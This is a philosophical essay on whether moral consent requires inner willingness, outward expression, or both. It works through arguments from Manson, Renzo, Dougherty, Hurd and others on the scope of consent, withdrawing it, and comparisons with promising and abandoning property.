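### Consent that cannot be completed in the mind

Manson proposes a requirement that lies between the attempt view and the public-evidence view. He starts from a distinction that the philosopher David Enoch draws. If you tell someone holding up an umbrella that the rain has stopped, you give her a reason to put it down, but only by pointing out a fact that already counted in favour of doing so. When a colonel orders a soldier to attack, the order itself creates the reason. The colonel intends to give the soldier a reason, intends him to recognise this, and intends the reason to depend on his recognising it. Enoch calls this robust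 reason-giving.

Revoking an order has the same structure, except that it takes a reason away. Manson argues that consent works the same way. Ruth intends to remove Ben's reason not to take the car by getting him to recognise that intention. She cannot do this in her head, because a thought gives Ben nothing to recognise. If she has only decided that he may have the car, she has not yet consented, just as someone who has decided to make a promise or place a bet has not yet done so.

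However, Ben does not have to recognise anything. If Ruth leaves him a note saying that he can take the car, she consents even if he never reads it. If he takes the car without having read it, he is to blame but does not wrong her. But if a colonel accidentally presses "send" on a prepared order, he gives no order, although troops who act on the message are blameless. We can now compare four requirements, assuming that the consent-giver is willing in every case.

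| Requirement | She sends the message by "telepathy" | She mumbles a yes that he cannot make out | She leaves a note that he never reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Met | Met | Met |
| Outward act aimed at recognition | Not met | Met | Met |
| Public evidence | Not met | Not met | Depends on whether unread evidence counts |
| Uptake | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Manson rejects what he calls the hybrid theory, on which an outward act reports consent that the person has already given privately. He argues that consenting is like giving an order, which does not report a private order. But his own account still requires both the intention and the behaviour. On the hybrid theory, Ruth waives her objection and then shows that she has, whereas on Manson's account she gives permission by showing Ben that she means to.

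Manson tests his view on two insincere speakers. In the first case, a woman has secretly decided to let a suitor kiss her hand, but she refuses him aloud because a richer suitor is watching. Manson thinks the first suitor wrongs her if he kisses it anyway, and any two-part theorist can agree that he lacks consent. In the second case, a woman tries to please her boss by inviting the boss to ride her motorcycle, which she believes is broken. She plans to act surprised when it won't start, but it does, and the boss rides off. Manson thinks she has given permission, though she never gave up her objection to the ride.

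The motorcycle case is awkward for him. He first supposes that the woman intends to make her boss falsely believe that she means to give permission, but later says she has the intention that consent requires. If she intends only to deceive, she fails his own test. A two-part theorist who takes willingness to be acceptance of the act should say that she did not consent, and explain in some other way why she cannot complain. One explanation, which Renzo suggests, is that people who deliberately mislead others about whether they consent forfeit the claim against them that their consent would otherwise have controlled.

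A mental theorist can also question whether consent changes reasons the way an order does. Manson accepts that a private change of mind can affect what others may do. If someone quietly loses her religious convictions, a remark that would have wronged her no longer does. But he does not think she has exercised a power over other people's duties. To show that consent is different, he imagines a surgeon who thanks a patient for signing a consent form and promises to take it into account when deciding whether it is permissible to operate. The surgeon has misunderstood, because that decision belongs to the patient. The example shows that her consent is authoritative, but not that she must express it to exercise that authority, so the argument still depends on how closely consent resembles a command.

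### Ideal and defective consent

Renzo thinks the debate has focused too much on what the consent-giver must do and too little on the consent-receiver. He distinguishes ideal from defective consent. Ruth's consent is ideal if she forms the attitude of waiving her claim, there are signs of it, and Ben's conduct responds to her attitude through those signs. If she forms the attitude but he pays no attention to it, her consent is defective. He still has permission, but he may have a duty to apologise, explain himself or make amends, even though she no longer has a claim that he do so.

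Renzo developed this distinction to explain what is missing when the parent on the security camera silently lets the estranged son have the money. Consent should guide what other people do, but the parent is adjusting to what the son will do anyway. A general is in a similar position if he hastily orders an attack because his soldiers are about to charge without orders. The order is binding, but something has gone wrong. Forgiveness can also be defective in Renzo's sense if the wrongdoer has not repented.

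The signs do not have to be communications. Renzo imagines that everyone is connected, whether they like it or not, to a device that lights up whenever they waive a claim. If Ruth's light comes on, she has not told Ben anything, just as she does not tell him she is hot by sweating. Yet Renzo sees nothing wrong with Ben taking her car. A device that detected only her desires would not be good enough, because she might want to lend him the car and still decide against it.

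Ben also cannot rely on a prediction. In an example from the philosopher Mollie Gerver, Katya's neighbour is abroad when a hurricane threatens his porch, and she infers that he would let her onto his property to reinforce the porch. It may well be right for her to go. But she would have made the same inference if he had decided on a whim to keep her out, so she is not responding to his decision. Renzo requires signs because they let the consent-receiver respond to the other person's actual decision.

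Renzo's ideal consent resembles a two-part theory, but its second part concerns Ben's conduct rather than Ruth's, and his permission does not depend on it. A two-part theorist could make it a condition of permission, but that would be too strict. Suppose Ruth clearly tells Ben aloud that he may have the car, but he isn't listening and takes it because he never cares whether he has permission. He shows her disrespect, but it is hard to believe that his indifference cancels the permission she has just given.

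### When willingness and expression merely coincide

Even an exact account of willingness and of expression doesn't settle how the two must match. Suppose Ruth has decided that Ben may have the car but has not told him. He asks for it from the next room, but the washing machine is running and she thinks he is offering her tea, so she shouts "yes". She is willing, and he reasonably takes her answer for permission. If consent required only willingness and expression, she would have consented. But she would have given the same answer if she had decided to refuse him the car.

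*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives a simpler example of this mistake. A woman thinks she is asking her partner for a kiss, he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, and he says yes. His answer does not count as consent, because a person cannot give consent without understanding that they are giving it. Even if he were willing to kiss her, his yes would not have expressed that willingness, because he meant that he was warm enough.

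Hurd's example of a speaker who says "yes" involuntarily raises the same problem if we add that the speaker happens to be willing. A harder case is one in which Ruth writes a message telling Ben he can have the car and saves it to send in the morning, but her phone sends it from her pocket. She wrote the message to give permission, but she had not yet given permission, just as Manson's colonel had not yet ordered the attack.

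Only a two-part theory has this problem. Under the mental and either-suffices views, Ruth consents before she shouts anything. Under the expressive view, her state of mind when she shouts does not matter. A two-part theorist thinks silent willingness leaves Ben without permission, so an accident should not be able to supply what is missing. If it could, the expression would contribute nothing of Ruth's own and would only give Ben evidence of an attitude the theorist has already judged insufficient.

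The theory therefore needs a matching condition. Ruth's willingness and her expression of it must cover the same act. She must express it because she is willing, and intend her behaviour to show that she is. When Ben takes the car, she must still be willing, and the permission she expressed must still be in force.

Requiring her willingness to cause her words would not be enough. Her decision to lend the car might make her so nervous that she says yes to tea she does not want. Her willingness to lend the car would then cause the "yes", but she would not be saying it to show that willingness. The attempt and uptake views exclude this case because they require her to try to communicate. The public-evidence view, taken literally, may not exclude it, because her shout gives Ben good evidence of an intention she does have.

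Consent can cover the same act for both people even if they picture it differently. If a friend texts that she is waiting outside in her car, you have understood her even if you expect a red Corvette and find a white Mini. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* applies this to a patient who lets a doctor put "a needle" in his arm. The doctor means a large biopsy needle, while the patient imagines the small kind that nurses use to draw blood. What he has permitted depends on what each of them understood by "needle" in that setting.

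| What the patient understands | What the doctor means | What he has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | The biopsy needle | The biopsy needle |
| A small hypodermic needle | Any medical needle | A small hypodermic needle |
| A small hypodermic needle | The biopsy needle | Nothing |

In the first row, the patient's surprise at the size of the needle makes no difference, because he agreed to a type of needle that includes this one. In the last row, the parties have not agreed on anything.

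A mismatch can matter even when nobody is to blame. In an example from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, a man asks to borrow a woman's lawn blower, and she hears "lawn mower" and says yes. They think he does nothing wrong by taking the blower, and that it hardly matters whether we say she consented. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that whether she consented does matter if the effects are reversible. If he had asked to keep the blower, she could ask for it back on the ground that she had never validly agreed to give it away.

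Both parts must also be present by the time of the act. The same article describes someone who is still deciding whether to lend her car when a friend correctly predicts that she will agree, and takes it. The article uses her outrage as evidence against the mental view, but a mental theorist can explain it just as well, since she had not yet decided to lend it.

### How far a permission reaches

A permission's scope is the range of acts it covers. If willingness and expression must cover the same act, that scope is limited to what the consent-giver was willing to allow. Dougherty rejects this limit in *The Scope of Consent*. Woodard gives an example in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. You invite a friend to stay in your summer home and tell her to bring her dog, which you think is a golden retriever but is actually a Labrador. Surely she may bring it. Woodard adds that this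 seems true even if you privately intended to exclude Labradors, which supports Dougherty's view that the public meaning of your words prevails over your private intentions.

A two-part theorist can accept only some of this. If you pictured the wrong breed but were willing for her to bring whatever dog she has, your attitude and your words match. If you secretly meant to exclude Labradors, they do not match, so you have not consented to this dog, though your friend is blameless because she had no way of knowing. Woodard notes that people who tie scope to intention could give this reply, and that Dougherty does not explicitly consider it.

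Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle bases the scope of consent on evidence of the consent-giver's intention rather than on the intention itself. Once someone has consented, and until she revokes her consent, it covers an act if two bodies of evidence sufficiently support the interpretation that she meant it to: the evidence available to the consent-receiver, and the evidence he would have after making the enquiries he ought to make. He may have to consider conventions, past dealings and how serious a mistake would be, and often he can simply ask. Dougherty's rationale is that the consent-receiver can cite consent to justify himself to the consent-giver.

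Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle confuses having consent with having checked for it. Suppose you ask a neighbour whether you can have a few friends round in her garden while she is away. She nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out her words, and then she has to leave. You might think it likely but not certain that she has agreed. Under Dougherty's principle, you can be sure that her consent does not cover the gathering, because your evidence is not good enough. Ichikawa thinks it does cover the gathering, and that you have a separate duty to make sure before you invite anyone.

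The principle also allows consent to grow without the consent-giver doing anything. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in hesitant English, and the doctor at first cannot tell whether he has understood. She then learns more about how he usually speaks and which medical terms he knows. On Ichikawa's reading of the principle, she thereby extends his consent to cover a biopsy, rather than discovering that he had already consented to one.

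Woodard raises a different problem for Dougherty, who holds that nobody can consent by accident but allows that people can consent to things they never meant to permit. For example, someone might agree to a sexual act under a slang name that she misunderstands, and the evidence might support a meaning she didn't intend. Woodard asks why people should control whether they consent but not what they consent to. Under the matching condition, people control both, since they permit only what they are willing to allow.

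The drawback is that Ben may have less permission than he could realise. If Ruth tells him to take the car on Saturday, privately meaning only a trip to the station, and he drives to the coast, he acts without her consent even if nothing she said suggested a limit. A theorist might reduce this problem by letting her words determine the scope of her consent as long as she is willing to some extent. But if her words are enough to permit a drive to the coast that she was not willing to allow, it is hard to see why her careless "yes" was not enough to permit the whole loan.

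### Changing one's mind

Outside binding contracts, people can normally take back their consent. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty asks why they can do this when they cannot take back a promise. If Bethany says you can cross her lawn, then withdraws her permission because she wrongly suspects you of stealing her garden gnome, you have to go round. Dougherty argues that this rule serves people better than one that makes consent irrevocable, because it lets them correct mistakes and respond to new information. It is also easier to follow, because asking someone what she thinks now is more reliable than remembering what she once agreed to. Bethany's autonomy alone does not explain the rule, since her earlier decision was also her own. The rule has exceptions. A landlord cannot always evict a tenant at will, and a patient who begs a surgeon to stop may be in too much pain for his refusal to count.

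Dougherty leaves open whether dissent is a mental state or a communication, which matters a great deal for two-part theories. Suppose Ruth tells Ben on Thursday that he can have the car, and means it, but on Saturday morning she changes her mind and says nothing. If consent requires willingness at the time of the act, her consent has ended, because consent that requires both willingness and expression ends when either is lost.

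Other accounts make withdrawal harder. Manson compares it to a command, because Ruth places Ben under a new duty. If withdrawal works like a command, she must do something intended to make him recognize what she is doing. The Due Diligence Principle likewise keeps consent in force until the consent-giver revokes it. Ichikawa reports that Dougherty requires the consent-giver to express an intention to reimpose the duty, but does not require uptake. In one example, a head of department ends a meeting with a phrase she uses to withdraw permission to stay in her office, but pranksters have told a new colleague that it means he can linger. Ichikawa agrees that withdrawal does not need uptake, but doubts that such a phrase would normally withdraw permission rather than express a wish for the visitor to leave.

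| What withdrawal requires | Ruth silently changes her mind | She texts "no", but Ben's phone is off | She texts "no", and he reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of willingness | Consent ends | Consent ends | Consent ends |
| An outward act | Consent continues | Consent ends | Consent ends |
| Uptake | Consent continues | Consent continues | Consent ends |

Requiring uptake for withdrawal is the least attractive of these options, because Ben could keep his permission by turning off his phone. Choosing between the other two is harder. If only an outward act can end consent, then Ben still has Ruth's consent on Saturday, although she is unwilling and only an old "yes" supports it. The two-part theory denies that a "yes" without willingness is consent, so its defender has to explain why her willingness on Thursday still counts on Saturday. Manson's account suggests an explanation. If consent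 is an act that changes what Ben owes her, the change may last until she reverses it with another act, just as an order stays in force after the colonel stops thinking about it.

Dougherty's argument from ease of use also supports requiring an outward act to withdraw consent when the consent-giver is absent. If Ben is already on the motorway, he cannot detect a silent change of mind. But a dental patient might decide she wants the dentist to stop and be too frightened to move or speak. If only an outward act can end her consent, the dentist does not wrong her by carrying on. This is hard to accept, which favours the strict reading, on which the loss of willingness ends consent. On that reading the dentist wrongs her, though he is not to blame if he had no way of noticing.

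Renzo offers a compromise that allows silent revocation unless the consent-giver deliberately misleads the other person. If Ruth changes her mind at breakfast but cheerfully hands Ben the key, she cannot later accuse him of taking the car without permission. If she changes her mind while he is away, he loses her permission. Some people will still commit wrongs that they could not have detected. The strict reading therefore gives consent-receivers a reason to ask again before relying on an old permission, and to make refusal easy while acting on a recent one. The dentist can agree with the patient beforehand to stop if she raises a hand, and he can pause to check on her if she goes rigid.

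## The case for requiring both

Whether consent requires both willingness and its expression is a separate question from how the two would have to fit together. The shortest argument for requiring both works by elimination.

### Ruling out each half on its own

1. If Ruth says yes but is unwilling, Ben does not have her permission.
2. If Ruth is willing but says nothing, Ben does not have her permission.
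3. If Ruth is willing and says yes, Ben has her permission.
4. So consent requires both willingness and its expression.

We still assume that Ruth is competent, informed and under no pressure, so only her willingness and her words vary between these cases, and the conclusion follows. Nobody denies that Ben has permission when she means yes and says it. Most writers also agree that an unwilling yes gives him none. Mental theorists have to say this. According to Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, the vast majority of people who think consent needs communication also require a suitable mental state, so they agree. Bolinger's careless yes is a reason for doubt, but she disagrees with both camps on this point.

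The argument therefore depends on the claim that silent willingness gives no permission. The mental view denies this, so a mental theorist will want a reason to accept it, and examples have not provided one. In a case from Alexander, Hurd and Westen that Dougherty summarises, Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party but doesn't want to ask him herself, so she asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Alexander, Hurd and Westen think that Jim has Jane's consent although nobody has communicated it to him. Dougherty finds this an odd case to use against a theory that requires behaviour, because Jane did express her decision when she spoke to Ken. The case is a problem only for theories that don't count speaking to Ken as the right kind of expression.

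Cases in which the consent-giver does nothing outward are a better test, but philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about cases with the same structure, and sometimes about the same case. Dougherty concludes that reasonable people can disagree about these cases and that another example is unlikely to help. This seems right, so the elimination argument will only persuade people who already reject the mental view.

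Some writers defend the expression requirement simply by saying that consent is an act. Hurd quotes David Archard's remark that it is "something I do rather than think or feel". But Ferzan points out in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape* that we do plenty of things in our heads. You can add two and two, or decide which ice cream to buy, without showing any sign of it. Even if consent is an act, Ruth might perform it in her head, unless something about this particular act prevents that.

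### The comparison with promises

In *Yes Means Yes* (2015), Dougherty tries to find such a reason by comparing consent with promising. Smith divides the argument into three steps, beginning with the similarities. If you promise someone theatre tickets, you owe the tickets to her in particular. She can release you from the promise, you wrong her if you break it, and you should then make it up to her, perhaps by apologising. Ben's duty not to take Ruth's car, which her consent would remove, has the same features.

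In an example quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016), Paula lets Tim use her car while she is away, and he agrees to water her plants. Dougherty thinks it would be odd if Tim had to communicate to make his promise, but Paula could give permission without communicating. Similarly, Paula might use a single letter to give Tim permission to stay in her house and to promise him a full fridge. It would be odd if he had the permission before she wrote the letter, but not the promise.

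Dougherty then explains why promises need communication. If a neighbour promises to look after your cat, you can rely on him and go on holiday. You also gain some control over what he does that week, and if he keeps his word you will trust him more. Dougherty argues that promises can only provide these benefits if people can hold each other to account for breaking them. To confront your neighbour effectively, you must both believe that he made the promise, and each believe that the other believes it. Dougherty calls this common belief, and thinks communication is "the only reliable way to guarantee" it.

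Consent is useful too, because it allows intimacy and lets surgeons alter our bodies, builders alter our houses, and all of us share our belongings. Dougherty argues that consent also depends on accountability. If Ben takes the car without permission, Ruth should be able to confront him, and this requires a common belief that she did not consent. Only public behaviour, typically communication, can reliably give them a common belief about whether she consented.

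Dougherty requires communication only when the stakes are high. Otherwise, he accepts public behaviour as enough. Suppose Ruth tells her sister on the phone that Ben can have the car on Saturday, and neither of them mentions it to him. Her decision is public, though she has not communicated it to Ben. If the loan is a minor matter, this could be enough. But if Ruth had told only her sister that she was willing to have an operation, that would not be enough for a surgeon.

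Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that the difference arises because, when the stakes are high, only an unambiguous signal will give both people the knowledge they need. But in general, the more serious a mistake would be, the more evidence we want before we act. A mental theorist can therefore say that if expression is evidence of consent and not part of it, we should expect the amount of expression required to rise with the stakes.

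Communication is also not the only way to create common belief, even if it is the most reliable. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that custom can sometimes create it. If you have looked after a friend's cat every summer for years, you may both come to believe that you have to do it this summer, though neither of you has said so. Dougherty could reply that a rule about promises or consent has to work for the whole range of situations people regularly face, even if some friends could manage without it. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on which rule works best in general, and a rule that requires communication also has drawbacks, since it deprives people of permissions that the consent-giver was glad to give.

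The comparison with promises may also support the wrong theory. Suppose Ruth absent-mindedly promises Ben a lift to the airport, with no intention of getting up that early. He can still hold her to it, because they both know what she said. If consent serves similar purposes, her careless "yes" about the car should also be enough, which would make willingness unnecessary. Alexander and colleagues describe Dougherty as holding that a promise, like consent, requires an attitude as well as communication. The attitude could be an intention to give one's word, which people can have without intending to keep it. Still, Ruth and Ben could most easily agree on whether she had consented if her words settled it. The argument from common belief therefore supports only the requirement that consent be expressed. The willingness requirement needs separate support, such as Ruth's interest in not giving permissions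 she never meant to give.

### Whether promises are a special case

Alexander and colleagues accept that promises need communication but deny that consent does. According to Smith, their reason is that promises create obligations and consent does not. Tim has to water the plants if he promises to, but he doesn't have to drive Paula's car just because she says he can use it.

The first of Smith's two answers is that consent does create an obligation, because the consent-giver can no longer complain about what she has permitted. Suppose a patient asks for an operation she doesn't strictly need. If she could consent and then sue the surgeon merely for operating, he would be taking a serious risk. Smith adopts Bolinger's idea that by consenting she takes on this risk herself, though she can still complain if he operates badly.

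This is unlikely to persuade Alexander, who already identifies consent with waiving one's right to object. On his view, the patient has given up a right, and we don't need to add that she has acquired a duty to keep quiet. Even if she has, the duty is hers, and she knows about it without telling anybody.

Smith's other answer is better. If communication is necessary because a transaction creates an obligation, it should be necessary for all and only the transactions that create one. The table shows what Smith says Alexander, Hurd and Westen believe about four transactions.

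| Transaction | Effect on duties | Do they require communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a promise | Creates a duty | Yes |
| Releasing someone from a promise | Removes a duty | Yes |
| Giving consent | Removes a duty | No |
| Withdrawing consent | Restores a duty | No |

Their answers about whether Paula must communicate her decision do not depend on whether it removes or restores a duty. Releasing Tim from his promise removes a duty, just as letting him use the car does, yet they accept the ordinary view that Paula has to tell him he is released. Withdrawing consent restores a duty, and they think she can withdraw it silently.

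Another possible difference is that a promise binds only if the other person accepts it, whereas consent needs no acceptance. Renzo mentions this idea and credits it to Japa Pallikkathayil. It would explain why people have to communicate their promises, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would have to communicate a release from a promise. If Tim has promised Paula that he will water the plants and she tells him not to bother, he no longer has to water them, whether or not he accepts the release.

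A mental theorist's simplest reply is that Paula can release Tim silently. Suppose she decides on holiday that she is tired of the plants and doesn't mind if they die. She doesn't tell Tim, who forgets to water them. People who think silent consent is possible will probably say he hasn't wronged her, and others will disagree, just as they do about the car. Renzo complains that this always happens when we model consent on another power. Someone who picks promising as the model has already assumed that consent needs communication.

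That is mostly fair, but releasing someone from a promise resembles consent very closely, so anyone who treats the two differently needs to explain why. Alexander, Hurd and Westen have not given an explanation that works. A mental theorist who treats the two alike doesn't need one.

### Duties that both people can know about

Another argument for requiring expression does not mention promises. Healey gave a version of it in 2015, in a passage that Renzo quotes.

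1. Consent exists to let people relate to each other as autonomous agents.
2. It can do this only if both of them are able, in principle, to know whether one has consented.
3. If consent were a private decision, only the person who made it would be able to know.
4. So consent is not merely a private decision.

The argument requires only that knowledge be possible. If Ruth tells Ben that he can have the car and he isn't listening, she has still consented, because he could have known.

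In *Consent and Normativity*, Hurtig offers what he calls a presumptive case for the mental view by attacking a more demanding view, on which Ruth's consent changes what Ben owes her only if he is aware of it, and he can be aware of it only if she communicates it. Hurtig replies that duties often change without our noticing. If your best friend betrays you, you no longer owe him the special concern that friends owe each other, even if you haven't found out yet. A legislature can give you a right you have never heard of.

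Hurtig applies the point to consent with the example of two people who can only communicate by post. One asks to stay at the other's house in two weeks. The host reads the letter on Monday and posts a reply that evening saying yes. The guest reads it on Wednesday. Hurtig finds it obvious that the host consented on Monday. He also mentions a volunteer whose completed consent form for a research study gets lost before it reaches the researcher, and a paralysed patient who is willing to have an operation but cannot tell the surgeon.

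These cases show that consent does not depend on the other person's awareness. But Hurtig assumes that consent must be either a mental state or a communicative act, and so treats evidence against one view as support for the other. The host and the volunteer are willing, and they have also put their willingness in writing. A two-part theorist who does not require uptake can therefore agree that they consented. The comparison with a legislature does not support the mental view either. People can have legal rights they don't know about because the legislature voted publicly and anyone can look up the result. If every member had only silently decided in favour of a bill, nobody would have gained a right. Of Hurtig's three examples of consent, only the paralysed patient gives no outward sign of willingness.

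Renzo makes two more serious objections. First, people can have the required knowledge without communicating. Partners, siblings and close friends are often good at reading each other, and one may realise that the other has decided to allow something before either has tried to say so. Second, arguments of this kind undermine themselves. If Ruth has to express herself so that Ben can know what she has decided, then her expression is a source of information about her decision, which is exactly the role the mental view gives it.

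A two-part theorist can answer Renzo's objection by separating the reason for having a rule from what the rule requires. Many legal systems require a signature and witnesses for a will because it would otherwise be hard to prove what the dead person wanted. But the signature is more than evidence, since without it there is no valid will, however sure the family may be about what the person wanted. Expression might likewise be part of consent even if we require it only because people need to know where they stand, so the objection is not decisive. But wills have this structure because the law gives it to them, and the theorist would still have to explain why consent has it too.

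### The person who can give no signal

Hurtig's paralysed patient raises the same problem as the person in Hurd's example, who welcomes someone's touch but can give no sign of it. Hurd thinks it would be cruel to say that this person cannot consent.

The theorist might first point out that we accept similar limits elsewhere. Even Hurd agrees with Alexander and Westen that promises require communication, so on her view someone who can give no signal cannot make a promise. It therefore cannot be cruel merely to say that a person lacks a moral power because she cannot communicate. But the consequences are worse for consent. Being unable to promise prevents her from making some arrangements, whereas being unable to consent means that a friend who holds her hand wrongs her, even though she is glad of it.

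Some acts can be justified without consent. The surgeon may be justified in operating on Hurtig's patient because the operation is urgent and in the patient's interests. Earlier permission may also justify an act. If a woman told her friend before she fell ill that he could always hold her hand, and she is still willing, then he has both her willingness and her expressed permission. But neither justification applies when someone has never been able to give a signal and her friend merely wants to comfort her.

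If the two-part theory required expression only from people who are able to communicate, silent willingness would count as consent in many of the cases the theory was meant to exclude. The parent watching the security camera cannot reach the son, and Ruth may decide to lend Ben the car while she is on a plane with no way of contacting him. The theorist could limit the exception to people who can never communicate, on the ground that losing the power to consent altogether is much worse than losing it for an afternoon. This would be humane and fairly easy to apply, but it would concede that willingness is sometimes enough for consent.

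Hurd agrees that we might blame the friend if he went ahead with no sign that she wanted him to, because he would be relying on hope rather than knowledge. So under both theories he should be careful. The theories differ on whether he has wronged her, and on that question the mental view is much easier to believe. This case is a stronger objection to the expression requirement than any of the cases involving letters or lost forms.

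### Giving up property

Mental theorists also point to abandonment, a moral power that they think anyone can exercise silently. In an example from Alexander that Dougherty quotes, Jane is tired of her lawn mower. She leaves it in her driveway, as she often does, but this time she intends never to claim it again. Jim takes it. Alexander thinks that Jim has not stolen the mower, because Jane had abandoned it, though he is guilty of attempted theft if he believed it was still hers. Alexander holds that consent also depends on the decision, and that anything a person does outwardly is only a sign of it.

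Ferzan uses a similar example about a bicycle. At first she concludes only that a moral power need not involve communication. She then argues that consent is more like abandonment than like promising, because consent and abandonment both serve our autonomy. She says our lives would be encumbered if we could not choose to cut ties with things we no longer want. But as Renzo points out, Ferzan also thinks that the power to promise rests on autonomy, so autonomy alone cannot explain why consent should resemble abandonment and not promising.

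Dougherty denies that people can abandon things by a private decision alone. Suppose Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party, and he messages her to say so. She decides to give it up because it isn't worth the journey, but she doesn't reply. Later she thinks she is being lazy and asks when she can collect it. She is surely asking for her own scarf, not for a present. If her private decision had been enough to abandon it, she would have had no more claim to it than anyone else. Dougherty allows that she could have abandoned the scarf without announcing it, since failing to claim something for long enough can be a sign that its owner has given it up. Requiring such a sign would not burden her much.

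American law on abandonment appears to support Dougherty's view. Ferzan acknowledges that it requires both an intention to abandon and an act of relinquishment, but she thinks it requires the act only to avoid problems of proof. Dougherty replies that it is simpler to read the act as part of abandonment itself. As with wills, the law could require the act because of concerns about proof, and the act could still be more than evidence.

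The scarf is a convincing counterexample to the claim that people can abandon property silently, but it does not show that consent needs expression. Abandonment is final, so it matters a great deal whether Harriet can change her mind before she has shown anyone what she decided. Consent is usually revocable. If she silently decides that Ian can wear the scarf, then changes her mind before he puts it on, she has lost nothing, and a mental theorist can say that he had permission until she changed her mind. Dougherty has therefore defeated one argument for the mental view without giving a new one for the two-part theory.

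Dougherty also doubts that we can learn much about bodies from property. It is hard to believe that there is a natural answer to who inherits when someone dies without a will, and the rules of abandonment are so complicated that they probably depend on law and custom too. The same may be true of permission to use someone's property. We might have to check the local statutes to find out whether strangers may walk across a farm if the owner has said nothing. Dougherty thinks that sexual rights depend much less on convention, though he notes that David Owens disagrees.

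Consent may not require the same thing everywhere. The usual debate assumes that one theory is correct for every kind of consent and every society, but Dougherty says this assumption is open to challenge. Suppose Ruth and Ben's household has agreed that nobody takes a car without hearing a yes from its owner. If Ruth silently decides to let Ben take her car, he still doesn't have permission, because they have made expression a condition of it. In another household, the keys may hang by the door for anyone who needs them, and nobody has to ask. A two-part theory could be true of the first household but not the second. But a theorist who wants to require expression for surgery or sex has to show that the requirement holds even where nobody has agreed to it.

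## The objection that expression matters only to blame

Mental theorists agree that Ben should not take Ruth's car before she has said anything, but they think this is only because he might wrong her. If he takes the car without knowing what she wants and she turns out to be willing, he is to blame for the risk he took, but he has not wronged her. This would explain why expression seems necessary for consent without making it part of consent.

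### Blame without a wrong

The explanation depends on Ferzan's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. A driver who accidentally runs someone over may do something wrong without being culpable. If someone shoots a man intending to kill him, and the man is already dead, the shooter is culpable but has not killed anyone. A court can still convict the shooter of attempted murder.

Mental theorists use this distinction to explain both disputed cases. If Ruth says yes without meaning it, Ben is like the driver, because he wrongs her through no fault of his own. Hurd takes this view of the doctor who vaccinated a woman after she held out her arm without understanding why. She thinks the doctor was excused but not justified, since we would not want him to do the same thing again if we could go back in time. If Ruth is willing but silent and Ben takes the car without caring what she thinks,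 he is like the man who shoots a corpse.

Ferzan calls the attitude that counts as consent "willed acquiescence", and describes it as deciding that something "is okay with me". It is weaker than a request, which implies that you want the thing to happen. You might let a neighbour cross your lawn without wanting him to.

She finds the same idea in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American civil law published by the American Law Institute. In one of its examples, a patient agrees to an operation on his nose. He would also like his tonsils out but forgets to mention it, and the surgeon removes them anyway. According to the Restatement, the patient's actual willingness counts as consent, so the surgeon is not liable to him. Most people would be appalled by this surgeon, but a mental theorist can attribute that reaction to the risk he took. The example carries limited legal weight because,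 as Ferzan acknowledges, nobody seems to have found a real case of this kind.

We can test the explanation by removing the risk. With Renzo's device, which lights up whenever someone waives a claim, Ben would know that Ruth is willing even though she has expressed nothing. On the mental view, he could then take the car without wronging her or deserving blame. A two-part theorist who requires Ruth to express her willingness herself must say that Ben still wrongs her.

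### Crossing the facts with the actor's beliefs

Alexander and colleagues develop this into an argument against defining consent as both an attitude and its communication. The argument compares what is true of the consent-giver with what the other person believes about her. Ruth may be willing or unwilling, and she may or may not have told Ben that he can have the car. Ben may believe any of these four combinations, whichever one is actually true, so there are sixteen possibilities. Most do not matter for the argument, and the table shows only the three that Dougherty discusses in his reply.

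| Facts about Ruth | What Ben believes | Mental view | Attitude plus communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, has not told him | Willing, has not told him | No wrong, not culpable | Wrong and culpable |
| Unwilling, has not told him | Unwilling, has not told him | Wrong and culpable | Wrong and culpable |
| Willing, has told him | Willing, has not told him | No wrong, not culpable | No wrong, but culpable for an attempt |

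The first two rows matter most. In the first, Ben correctly believes that Ruth is happy to lend him the car. In the second, he knows that she is not. If consent requires communication, he knowingly acts without consent in both cases. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the two-part definition makes him equally culpable in both. This would be hard to accept about a car, and much harder about sex.

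They think the third row may be even worse for the definition. Suppose Ruth calls out that Ben can have the car, but he doesn't hear her. He knows from another source that she is willing, and he takes the car. If consent does not require uptake, he has her consent, but he believes that she hasn't expressed her willingness, so he seems to be attempting to take the car without consent. Dougherty answers that this only repeats the original disagreement. If communication is necessary, it is not odd to blame someone who thinks he is acting without it. This answer is fair, because the third row seems absurd only to someone who already thinks that willingness is enough.

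Dougherty also replaces his opponents' example with a stronger one. In theirs, a woman wants sex but physically resists so that her partner will not think badly of her. Many people would want to punish a man who ignored her resistance, whatever she secretly wanted. In Dougherty's example, Sid and Sara are both inexperienced and shy. Each intends to have sex if the other does, and each has given up any complaint about it, but neither tries to communicate this. Sid believes that Sara is willing because he assumes she would refuse if she were not. They have sex. Dougherty's view implies that Sara did not consent, and he accepts that the view would have a serious problem if it required him to treat Sid like a man who knowingly has sex with an unwilling woman.

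A two-part theorist could try to avoid the problem by counting Sara's silence as expression. Ferzan points out that people who require expression often count a failure to object. She normally snaps at her son when he kicks her chair at dinner. If one evening she doesn't mind and says nothing, she thinks he could reasonably take her silence as permission, and she could not tell him off the next day. But her son knows how she usually reacts. Sid has no such history to rely on, and Sara might have been silent because she was frightened. Dougherty thinks this kind of silence is too ambiguous to be consent, so he needs another answer.

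### Degrees of wrong

He answers that whether an act is permissible is a separate question from how bad it is. An act is either permissible or not, but some impermissible acts are much worse than others. Someone who steals a pear and someone who murders an innocent person both act impermissibly, and both may be fully aware of what they are doing. We can call both culpable without thinking them equally culpable, because their wrongs differ greatly in seriousness.

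Similarly, Dougherty thinks that sex without someone's consent is much worse if it is also against her will. Sid acts wrongly because Sara has not expressed her consent, but his wrong is far less serious than that of someone who acts against another person's will. The two-part definition implies only that both acted without consent, which does not commit Dougherty to giving them the same punishment.

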